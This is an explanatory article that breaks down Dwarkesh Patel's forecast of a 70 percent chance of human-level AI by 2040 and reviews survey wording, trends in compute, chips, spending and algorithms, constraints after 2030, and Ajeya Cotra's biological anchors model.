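# Will human-level AI arrive by 2040? How the probabilities are built, and how to weigh a plateau

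## The 2023 forecast of 70 percent by 2040 and what it claims

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. There is no established method for predicting when it will arrive. Forecasters extrapolate from computing power and test scores, reason from the history of other technologies, or poll experts, and usually express the result as a probability that it arrives by some year. An AI timeline is a set of such probabilities covering every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that over five years expert forecasts had moved from mid-century towards the near term.

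The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023), in his 26 December essay *Will scaling work?*, gave a 70 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 30 percent chance that the sceptics are right about current language models. "Scaling" here means training larger models on more data with more computation. The two forecasts leave out some possibilities, even though they add up to 100 percent.

### The Believer and the Skeptic

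Patel wrote most of the essay as a debate between two characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. They argue about large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots and learn by predicting the next word of a text.

The Skeptic and the Believer begin with data. The Skeptic estimates that a model able to write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 arithmetic operations to train and need 100,000 times more text than developers seem to have. The Believer expects models to produce their own training material. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries can learn from that success, raise its success rate and go on to harder problems.

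Next they dispute whether scaling has worked so far. The Believer says that performance improved steadily while computation grew roughly 100 million-fold, and the Skeptic replies that the tests mostly measure memory. They also disagree over whether predicting text forces a model to learn how the world works. In an appendix, Patel discusses two questions he felt less sure about: whether models can absorb a new insight at once, as people do, and whether the human brain, which has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, is itself a case of successful scaling.

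The Believer's estimate of how far models can improve explains why the final forecast names algorithms and hardware as well as scale. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3. The Believer estimates that developers could scale GPT-4 up another 10,000 times before spending one percent of world GDP, and that better algorithms and chips would make the result equivalent to a model scaled up 100 million times. Spending would therefore contribute four orders of magnitude, and algorithms and chips another four. The Skeptic thinks nine are needed, plus whatever computation the models use to generate their own training data. That difference is small by the standards of this debate, and the characters disagree much more about whether the supply of useful training data can keep pace.

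Patel then stops writing in character and leans towards the Believer. Some advocates of scaling had predicted the course of events years ahead, while no sceptic had predicted a model as capable as GPT-4 that would still fail to generalise. But fusion power, flying cars and nanotechnology all looked possible in theory and turned out to be very hard in practice, and Patel saw little hope for the models if self-generated data failed. The essay closes with "tentative probabilities" of 70 percent that "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances will get us to AGI by 2040", and 30 percent that "the skeptic is right" and that "LLMs and anything even roughly in that vein is fucked".

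### A probability attached to a date

The 70 percent is a subjective probability, a degree of belief that can be stated as betting odds. It is not a measured frequency, because the years to 2040 happen only once. At 70 percent, Patel should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if AGI arrives by 2040, and to sell the same ticket for anything above 70 cents. The fair odds are 7 to 3. A single outcome cannot show whether 70 percent was the right probability, since a forecaster who gives that number expects to lose three such bets in ten. Others can check a long run of forecasts to see whether about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen.

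Patel remarks that AI companies no longer publish much of their research, and assumes that the hidden evidence would shorten the timeline. But a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after seeing the possible evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A forecaster who expects hidden evidence to raise the probability on average should therefore raise it now. Either the 70 percent already included this adjustment, or it was slightly too low given Patel's assumption.

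The date makes the belief one point on a curve. If one plots the probability of arrival by each successive year, the line can rise or stay flat but never fall, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on an early survey of AI researchers, contains a plot of this kind. Patel fixed the curve only at 2040. The year of even odds has to come earlier than that, and how much earlier depends on the curve's shape. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of arrival is the same in every year. Sixteen years separate the essay from the start of 2040, and the chance of getting through all of them without AGI is 30 percent, so the yearly chance p satisfies

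(1 − p)^16 = 0.3

This gives p of about 7.2 percent and a 50 percent chance of AGI by early 2033. Under the same assumption, if three of the sixteen years pass without AGI, the probability of meeting the deadline falls to 1 − 0.3^(13/16), or about 62 percent, unless news has raised the yearly chance. A forecaster who still said 70 percent in December 2026 would therefore have become somewhat more optimistic about the pace.

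### What would have to arrive

Patel never defines AGI. The essay starts with "powerful AIs" that can "automate most cognitive labor", moves to "transformative AI" and ends with "AGI", and Patel treats the three as roughly the same thing.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences, as AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky and note that forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An AI system could reach human level in the lab years before it had such an effect. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first adoption. The delay may be much shorter for AI, because software spreads faster than electrical equipment did, but forecasts of human-level AI and of transformative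 AI still concern different events.

Surveys of researchers mostly use a third term, high-level machine intelligence or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a world in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Every task includes wiring a house and performing surgery, so the bar is well above Patel's "most cognitive labor". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for something easier, machines that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person. In 2012 and 2013 they polled 170 people working in AI, and the median respondent gave even odds of such machines by 2040, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

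The wording of a survey question alone can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, shortly before Patel's essay came out. They asked some about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

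The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, which contradicts Sarma and colleagues' explanation that full automation also requires economic deployment. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction. The automation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and picturing particular jobs may have made full automation look harder. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that when the research group behind the survey pooled the answers to both questions, the median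 expert gave only a 20 percent chance by 2048. This is far below 50 percent by 2047, though the two summaries also average the experts in different ways.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years gave it even odds of arriving within 34 years, while those asked for the year in which it would reach fixed probabilities gave it even odds within 17. Patel's forecast gives a probability for a fixed year, the form that produced later dates, so there is no reason to think the format inflated the 70 percent.

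Later surveys were designed to leave less to interpretation. In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI specialists and practised forecasters, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This standard is still demanding, but it excludes the physical work that HLMI includes. Patel's target is lower than either because it requires only that AI can do most cognitive work, with no stated level of skill and no limit on cost.

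### Two claims in one number

Patel's 70 percent is the probability that two claims are both true. The first is that more scale, better algorithms and better hardware are together enough to reach human-level AI (the three-driver assumption). The second is that they get there by 2040. Two claims are never more likely to both be true than either is alone, so anyone who accepts Patel's forecast must give the three-driver assumption a probability of at least 70 percent. They must also give arrival by 2040 a probability of at least 70 percent, given that the assumption is true.

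If "AGI by 2040 through the three drivers" has a probability of 70 percent, the other 30 percent should cover every way it could fail to happen. Patel describes that 30 percent more narrowly, as the Skeptic being right about language models. This description denies the first claim and does not mention the second, so two cases have no clear place in the forecast.

| | Human-level AI by 2040 | No human-level AI by 2040 |
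|---|---|---|
| The three drivers suffice | Patel's 70 percent | No clear place: the drivers work, but take longer |
| The three drivers do not suffice | No clear place: another approach succeeds in time | The Skeptic is right and nothing replaces language models in time: the core of Patel's 30 percent |

The upper right cell deserves substantial weight. Patel considers it "pretty clear that some amount of scaling" would produce transformative AI, but that doesn't settle whether anyone can supply that amount by a given year. A shortage of data might delay the result by ten years without preventing it. War, regulation, a deliberate slowdown or a collapse in investment could also delay it. Patel's forecast, unlike the HLMI survey, does not exclude such disruptions.

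The lower left cell looks small on Patel's account, since Patel calls the path without scaling "much longer and more intractable". Its size also depends on what counts as algorithmic progress. If any new design for AI counts, the cell is empty simply because every possible AI runs some algorithm on some hardware, and the three-driver assumption is close to a truism. A narrower reading limits the assumption to language models and their near descendants, so that evidence could count against it. Patel's phrase "anything even roughly in that vein" suggests this narrower reading. It should include training a language model on its own successful attempts, because the Believer's case relies on that. It would exclude a system that learned from only as much experience as a child gets, without a vast body of text.

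With the cells separated, the chance of human-level AI by 2040 follows from an identity:

P(by 2040) = P(drivers suffice) × P(by 2040 | suffice) + P(do not suffice) × P(by 2040 | do not suffice)

The vertical bar means "given that". The identity holds for any probabilities. Arrival by 2040 falls in exactly one of the two left-hand cells, so its probability is the sum of theirs. Each cell's probability is the probability of its row multiplied by the chance of arrival by 2040 within that row.

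Patel's two numbers do not determine the terms on the right. Each line below keeps the upper left cell at 70 percent, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Drivers suffice | By 2040, if they suffice | By 2040, if they do not | By 2040 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 10% | 72% |
| 90% | 78% | 10% | 71% |

The first line reads the essay literally. It assumes that scaling, if it works at all, is certain to work within sixteen years, and few people would be that confident. In the other two lines the total hardly changes, while the chance that language models fall short drops from 30 percent to 20 and then to 10. Subtracting a forecast for 2040 from 100 percent therefore doesn't give the probability of a plateau, a lasting stop or sharp slowdown in the progress of current architectures before human level.

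The expert panel similarly split its question into whether AGI will arrive and when. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25 percent chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, lower than the 25 percent a reader would take from the conditional dates alone. This figure is approximate, because multiplying the medians of two separate answers does not necessarily give the median of the combined forecast.

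Evidence about AI progress usually bears on some terms of the identity more than others. Arguments for a ceiling on current architectures concern P(drivers suffice). So does Todd's (2026) judgment, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that the four technical drivers named in a March 2025 forecast had all kept working. Growth in spending and chip production mostly affects P(by 2040 | suffice). That term also rises if AI speeds up AI research, which is the main reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. For P(by 2040 | do not suffice), forecasters have to rely on the history of other technologies because the successful approach may not exist yet, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Surveys and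 prediction markets usually cover only the total on the left, so readers cannot tell from a shift in the answers which term has changed.

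## How fast computing power, chips and algorithms have improved

The chance that the three drivers produce human-level AI by 2040, if they can produce it at all, depends on how fast each one grows and for how long. Sarma and colleagues count computing trends and capital investment among the inputs that help predict AI progress, because computing follows the economics of hardware and investors are risking their own money. Developers have increased the computing used for their largest models four- or fivefold every year. Better algorithms have added a similar gain, though researchers disagree widely about its size, and part of it seems to depend on the growth in computing.

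### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When a developer discloses the model's size and the amount of text it learned from, outsiders can calculate training compute by counting roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token (a word or part of a word). Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the training run and the share of that speed achieved in practice. Leading developers now disclose little of this information, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain.

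The research institute Epoch AI keeps the main public record of training compute. In 2022 it found that the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's later *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which included newer models, found growth of four to five times a year for all notable models, the largest models of their time, language models alone and the top models of individual companies. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, puts the rate for the leading language models since 2020 at five times a year (90 percent interval of four to six), which means their training compute has doubled every 5.2 months. If that rate continued until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times more compute than those of early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

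The average since 2020 may overstate the current pace. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, reports that growth in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has slowed somewhat because developers found better uses for their chips. One is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. It used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it, so the compute spent on it can now grow only as fast as the total.

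Training runs have also grown faster than the supply of chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold, the run's share doubles every year. Starting from 2 percent, the largest run would need all of that computing power in less than six years.

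Training runs still have some room to grow faster than the chip supply, because most AI computing probably goes to other uses, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were getting about a third of the computing that came online that year, and that their share was rising. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But the companies need much of that capacity to serve customers, and a rising share can only postpone the point at which training runs grow no faster than the chip supply.

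### Chips and spending

Since 2023, AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year, after inflation. Epoch AI found that it barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An earlier Epoch AI database showed leading chips becoming 30 percent more cost-effective a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts the rate of improvement at about 1.5 times a year over six decades.

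Faster circuits account for only part of this. The raw number of operations per second has grown by about 20 percent a year, and the rest comes from circuits specialised for neural networks and from arithmetic with shorter numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, the switch from standard 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit arithmetic gave chips about a tenfold boost. Designers can halve the length of a 16-bit number only four more times before reaching a single bit.

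Performance per watt matters because a data centre can draw only so much power. At the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), efficiency doubles every two years. Construction data imply a similar gain. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, while the record for computing capacity at a single site, also from Epoch AI, has doubled every seven. Power capacity is therefore growing 2.3 times a year and computing capacity 3.3 times, so computing capacity per watt is rising by a little over 40 percent a year. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit.

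Spending has grown faster than chips have improved. Capital expenditure by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown 70 percent a year since the release of GPT-4, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, which uses company filings. Dylan Patel put total AI capital expenditure at a little over $1 trillion for 2026. In the United States, investment in data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

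These figures are roughly consistent. Multiplying 1.7-fold growth in spending by a 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar gives 2.5, the growth in computing power sold. For training runs, a 3.5-fold yearly rise in cost multiplied by 1.49 gives 5.2. The match is partly luck, because the periods differ and the companies also spend on buildings, but it suggests that higher spending has contributed more than better chips, especially to the largest runs.

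### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (OpenAI, 2020) tracked it for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

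For language models, the usual reference is a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues examined 231 models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Ho later collected this and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The table converts figures from both sources to yearly gains.

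| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at a fixed score | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023, as first published | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| The same language-model study with updated data | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Language models compared across many benchmarks (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%) |
| Compute needed by successive models of similar capability (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 (80%) |
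| Ho's own guess for all stages of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Forecasters often assume that algorithms improve three to six times a year, a range that covers the middle of these estimates but understates their uncertainty. Some of the spread comes from the methods. The simplest is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it and fit a line to their training compute over time. Few models reach any given level, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year.

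Other researchers fit an equation that relates compute, date and performance across many models at once. This approach uses more data but needs stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false". Developers with more compute may also have better methods, in which case researchers can mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

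The estimates also differ in what they count. Most largely miss improvements in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach models to follow instructions and to reason, because developers publish little about the compute it uses. Ho cites a rough estimate that the first reasoning models were worth a tenfold gain on science and mathematics tests. But developers also tune models to the tests, which can make progress look faster than it is. A model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capability for 3 percent of its training compute, but that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train the original.

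Better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that most of it came from replacing raw web text with filtered and machine-written text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared the improvement in model design from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2 with the improvement in training text from 2019 to 2025. Data contributed more, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models hardly mattered. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when data and model size are held fixed.

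Whether a gain comes from algorithms or data makes little difference to a forecast, as long as the gain continues, but it would matter if the gain came from using more compute.

### Gains that depend on scale

The high estimates seem odd to Ho. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years after GPT-2, should have needed about a million times less compute for the same performance, but the two models do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

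Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, based their explanation on training many small models. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. Transformers, which process all the words of a passage in parallel, then replaced them. The team removed later refinements one at a time and found that most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Together, all the changes since the LSTM reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, whereas multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7.

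The Transformer reduced the compute needed for training by a larger factor in larger runs, from about 8 at a low level of performance to 29 at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute used in 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale, and the remaining improvements contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88 percent of the gain came from the two changes that depend on scale.

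The calculation falls short of the 2024 study's 22,000-fold figure by a factor of 6.5. It also relies on a long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10^17 operations to models trained with about 10^22. The researchers could not rule out that the LSTMs would have scaled as well as Transformers with better settings. Still, the general finding fits a comparison in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which cites gains of 1.5 times a year in small pretraining runs and 2.5 times a year at the frontier.

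If the finding is right, compute and algorithms are not separate drivers of progress. A developer that stopped increasing compute would also stop gaining the extra efficiency that comes with scale. In the team's example, the measured rate of improvement depends entirely on the model used for comparison. A company trains ever larger Transformers of one modern type and invents nothing new. Their efficiency improves by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but by zero compared with a standard Transformer, because that advantage stays at a factor of two. A historical rate measured against old models therefore cannot simply be projected forward from today's models.

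Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. A method that works best at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so a shortage of chips would slow discovery. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance at the frontier to compute. In its data, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithms that all developers shared improved efficiency 7.5-fold.

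### Effective compute

Forecasters combine the drivers in a single quantity, effective compute. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

If developers use four times as much compute and their algorithms need a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen twelvefold. The fourfold increase already includes better chips and higher spending. Genewein and colleagues instead multiply separate factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round this down to ten times a year.

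Growth rates multiply, so adding their logarithms is easier. Twelvefold growth a year is log10(12), or 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. The illustrative example below compares constant growth from the start of 2027 to the end of 2040 with a slowdown after 2030.

| Period | Compute × algorithms, per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2040, constant growth | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1.08 | 15.1 |
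| 2027–2030, before a slowdown | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1.08 | 4.3 |
| 2031–2040, after a slowdown | 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 2027–2040, with the slowdown | | | 8.8 |

With the slowdown, about half of the fourteen-year gain arrives in the first four years. This is one reason some forecasters put a high probability on the next few years and a lower probability on each year after that. If the slowdown began after 2028, the total gain would be 7.5 orders of magnitude.

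Uncertainty about algorithms matters more here than uncertainty about compute. If algorithms improve 1.6 times a year and compute keeps growing 4 times a year, effective compute grows by 11.3 orders of magnitude in fourteen years. Ho's 80 percent interval for algorithmic progress, 2 to 50 times a year, gives 12.6 to 32 orders of magnitude. The upper figure is not a credible forecast for 2040, because it requires an extraordinary rate to last for fourteen years.

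Effective compute also leaves out some differences between its two factors. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses the concept, lists several. Some training steps have to happen one after another, so a thousand times more chips cannot always replace a thousand times more time. Better algorithms may also reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. Distillation, for example, can make a small model almost as good as an existing large one, but someone has to train the large one first.

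### What could slow growth after 2030

Chip manufacturing is probably the hardest limit to get around. TSMC in Taiwan makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones, so AI could grow by taking a larger share. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might support only 20 percent annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30 percent a year, total computing power would then grow about 1.5 times a year, close to the 1.4 times in the example.

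The article adds that slower compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and that the supply of researchers is limited. As easy discoveries run out, keeping progress constant requires an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can sustain that growth for long unless AI takes over part of the research. If compute and workforce growth both slow sharply, 80,000 Hours expects progress that used to take two years to require five to seven. At the slower rates in the example, it would take nearly five.

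Electricity looks like a serious constraint if current trends continue. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, power demand grows about 1.8-fold a year and reaches roughly 550 gigawatts by the end of 2030. All American power plants together have a capacity of about 1,230 gigawatts. According to The Information, the consultancy McKinsey projects data centre demand of only 156 gigawatts by 2030. That forecast implies that computing power will grow considerably more slowly or that chip efficiency will improve much faster.

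Companies can work around a local power shortage. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and 80,000 Hours thinks they could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. They can also spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI has analysed how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It separately projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which is quick for heavy industry. But announced capacity is a poor guide to what exists. In April 2026, Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation out of more than 9 planned by 2029.

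The financial limit could come sooner. At the five large companies, capital expenditure has grown by 70 percent a year and cash from operations by 23 percent. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of that year, after which the companies as a group would need savings, loans or new shares to keep up the pace. Oracle's spending had already passed its cash from operations, while Microsoft's was projected to do so in 2028. The companies remain profitable, partly because they pay for data centres at once but deduct the cost from profits over many years. Several have turned to outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon sold bonds. This funding gets more expensive when share prices fall or interest rates rise, so a loss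 of confidence among investors could slow the growth of computing even without a technical setback.

AI revenue is the main argument that the spending will last. Dylan Patel estimated that a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which studied Anthropic's plans, concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That judgment covers the next few years. Patel's forecast of more than $2 trillion of capital expenditure in 2028 implies growth of around 40 percent a year, well below 70 percent. At 70 percent a year from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8 percent of today's world GDP, which only AI that earned trillions could justify.

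Developers have partly answered the Skeptic's objection about training data as the Believer proposed, by training models on their own successful attempts. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can verify the result. It is harder for tasks such as running a project for a year, where feedback arrives late and people disagree about what counts as success. Recording how people do every job, millions of times over, could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and similar objections and concludes that a data shortage would slow very rapid progress without stopping it. Even a delay of several years matters for a forecast to 2040.

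### From inputs to capabilities

Forecasters cannot tell from these growth rates what a given model will be able to do. Genewein and colleagues treat the amount of available compute as fairly predictable, but its translation into capabilities as much harder to forecast. They accept that steady exponential growth in effective compute might produce linear or exponential growth in capabilities, or something in between. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows, but forecasters cannot use them to work out the error rate at which a model could run a laboratory or manage a company. Even among existing models, compute does not closely track capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found differences of up to 61 times in the compute that developers needed for the same capability.

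Patel's debate illustrates how much depends on the missing link. The Skeptic thought AI would need about nine orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4, not counting compute for generating data. Twelvefold annual growth since GPT-4's release in March 2023 adds about four orders by the end of 2026. The other five would arrive in mid-2031 with constant growth and in spring 2032 with the slowdown, a difference of less than a year. If the requirement were fifteen orders, constant growth would meet it in early 2037, while growth with the slowdown would still be two orders short at the end of 2040.

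## Models that estimate how much computation human-level AI needs

To predict a date for human-level AI from growth in effective compute, forecasters must estimate how much effective compute it requires. Nobody knows that amount, so some forecasters assign probabilities to a wide range of amounts and compare them with a forecast of how much will be available. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of these compute-centred models now fall in the 2030s.

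The forecaster first fixes a reference year for algorithms. They assign probabilities to the number of operations needed with that year's methods. They then forecast the effective compute available to the largest training run in each later year, counted in the same units. The probability for a given year is the chance that the requirement is no larger than the supply:

P(by year t) = P(required compute ≤ compute available in year t)

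Someone who gives a 40 percent chance that 10^33 operations are enough to train human-level AI, and expects developers to have exactly that many in 2030, gets a 40 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. This is really the chance that developers will have enough computation by then. Human-level AI could come later if data, engineering or regulation delayed it, or earlier if someone found a method that needs less computation.

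### Biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would together count as transformative AI. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she used it to estimate the computation needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. There are several ways to count the computation that went into producing a brain, and each gives a different "anchor" for the estimate.

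The anchors with the most weight start from the brain's processing speed. Cotra's central estimate was about 10^15 operations a second, raised to 10^16 for a transformative model because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains. A network of that speed, built like the largest ones of the time, would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training compute then follows from a formula:

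training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second, the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words for a language model). P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples needed, which grows with model size. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Biological Anchors* that, at Cotra's central values, the factors other than H multiply to about 10^30.

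The horizon length depends on how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Alexander's examples are a slot machine, which pays out in a second, and a new company, which may take ten years to show results. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called this the biggest source of uncertainty. Short horizons might be enough for customer service, where the right reply usually depends on the last few sentences. But to master unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do, a model might have to practise on many long examples of learning a whole skill.

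Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises the resulting estimates:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (operations, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 |
| Genome | Brain's speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 |
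| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The evolution estimate assumes about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Google's PaLM, a large model from 2022, used 17 orders of magnitude less computation than the estimate's total.

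Cotra put 65 percent on the three neural network anchors together, including 30 percent on the medium horizon, and 10 percent each on the genome and evolution anchors. The lifetime anchor got only 5 percent, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones and because such a low estimate implied that transformative AI could almost exist already. The last 10 percent covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

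Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025, up to one percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining these assumptions with the estimated requirement gave about an 8 percent chance that the computation would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra rounded the median from 2052 to 2050, judging that the early probabilities were too high because the model left out unforeseen obstacles, and the late ones too low because it left out undiscovered methods.

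Assumptions about the supply of compute matter at least as much as the anchors. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's requirements but took its estimates of compute growth from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. This moved the model's median date for transformative AI to about 2090. With their inputs, the model gave roughly a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median superforecaster, asked directly, gave 3.75 percent, so they evidently doubted more than the growth of compute. Their forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong when the comparison came out.

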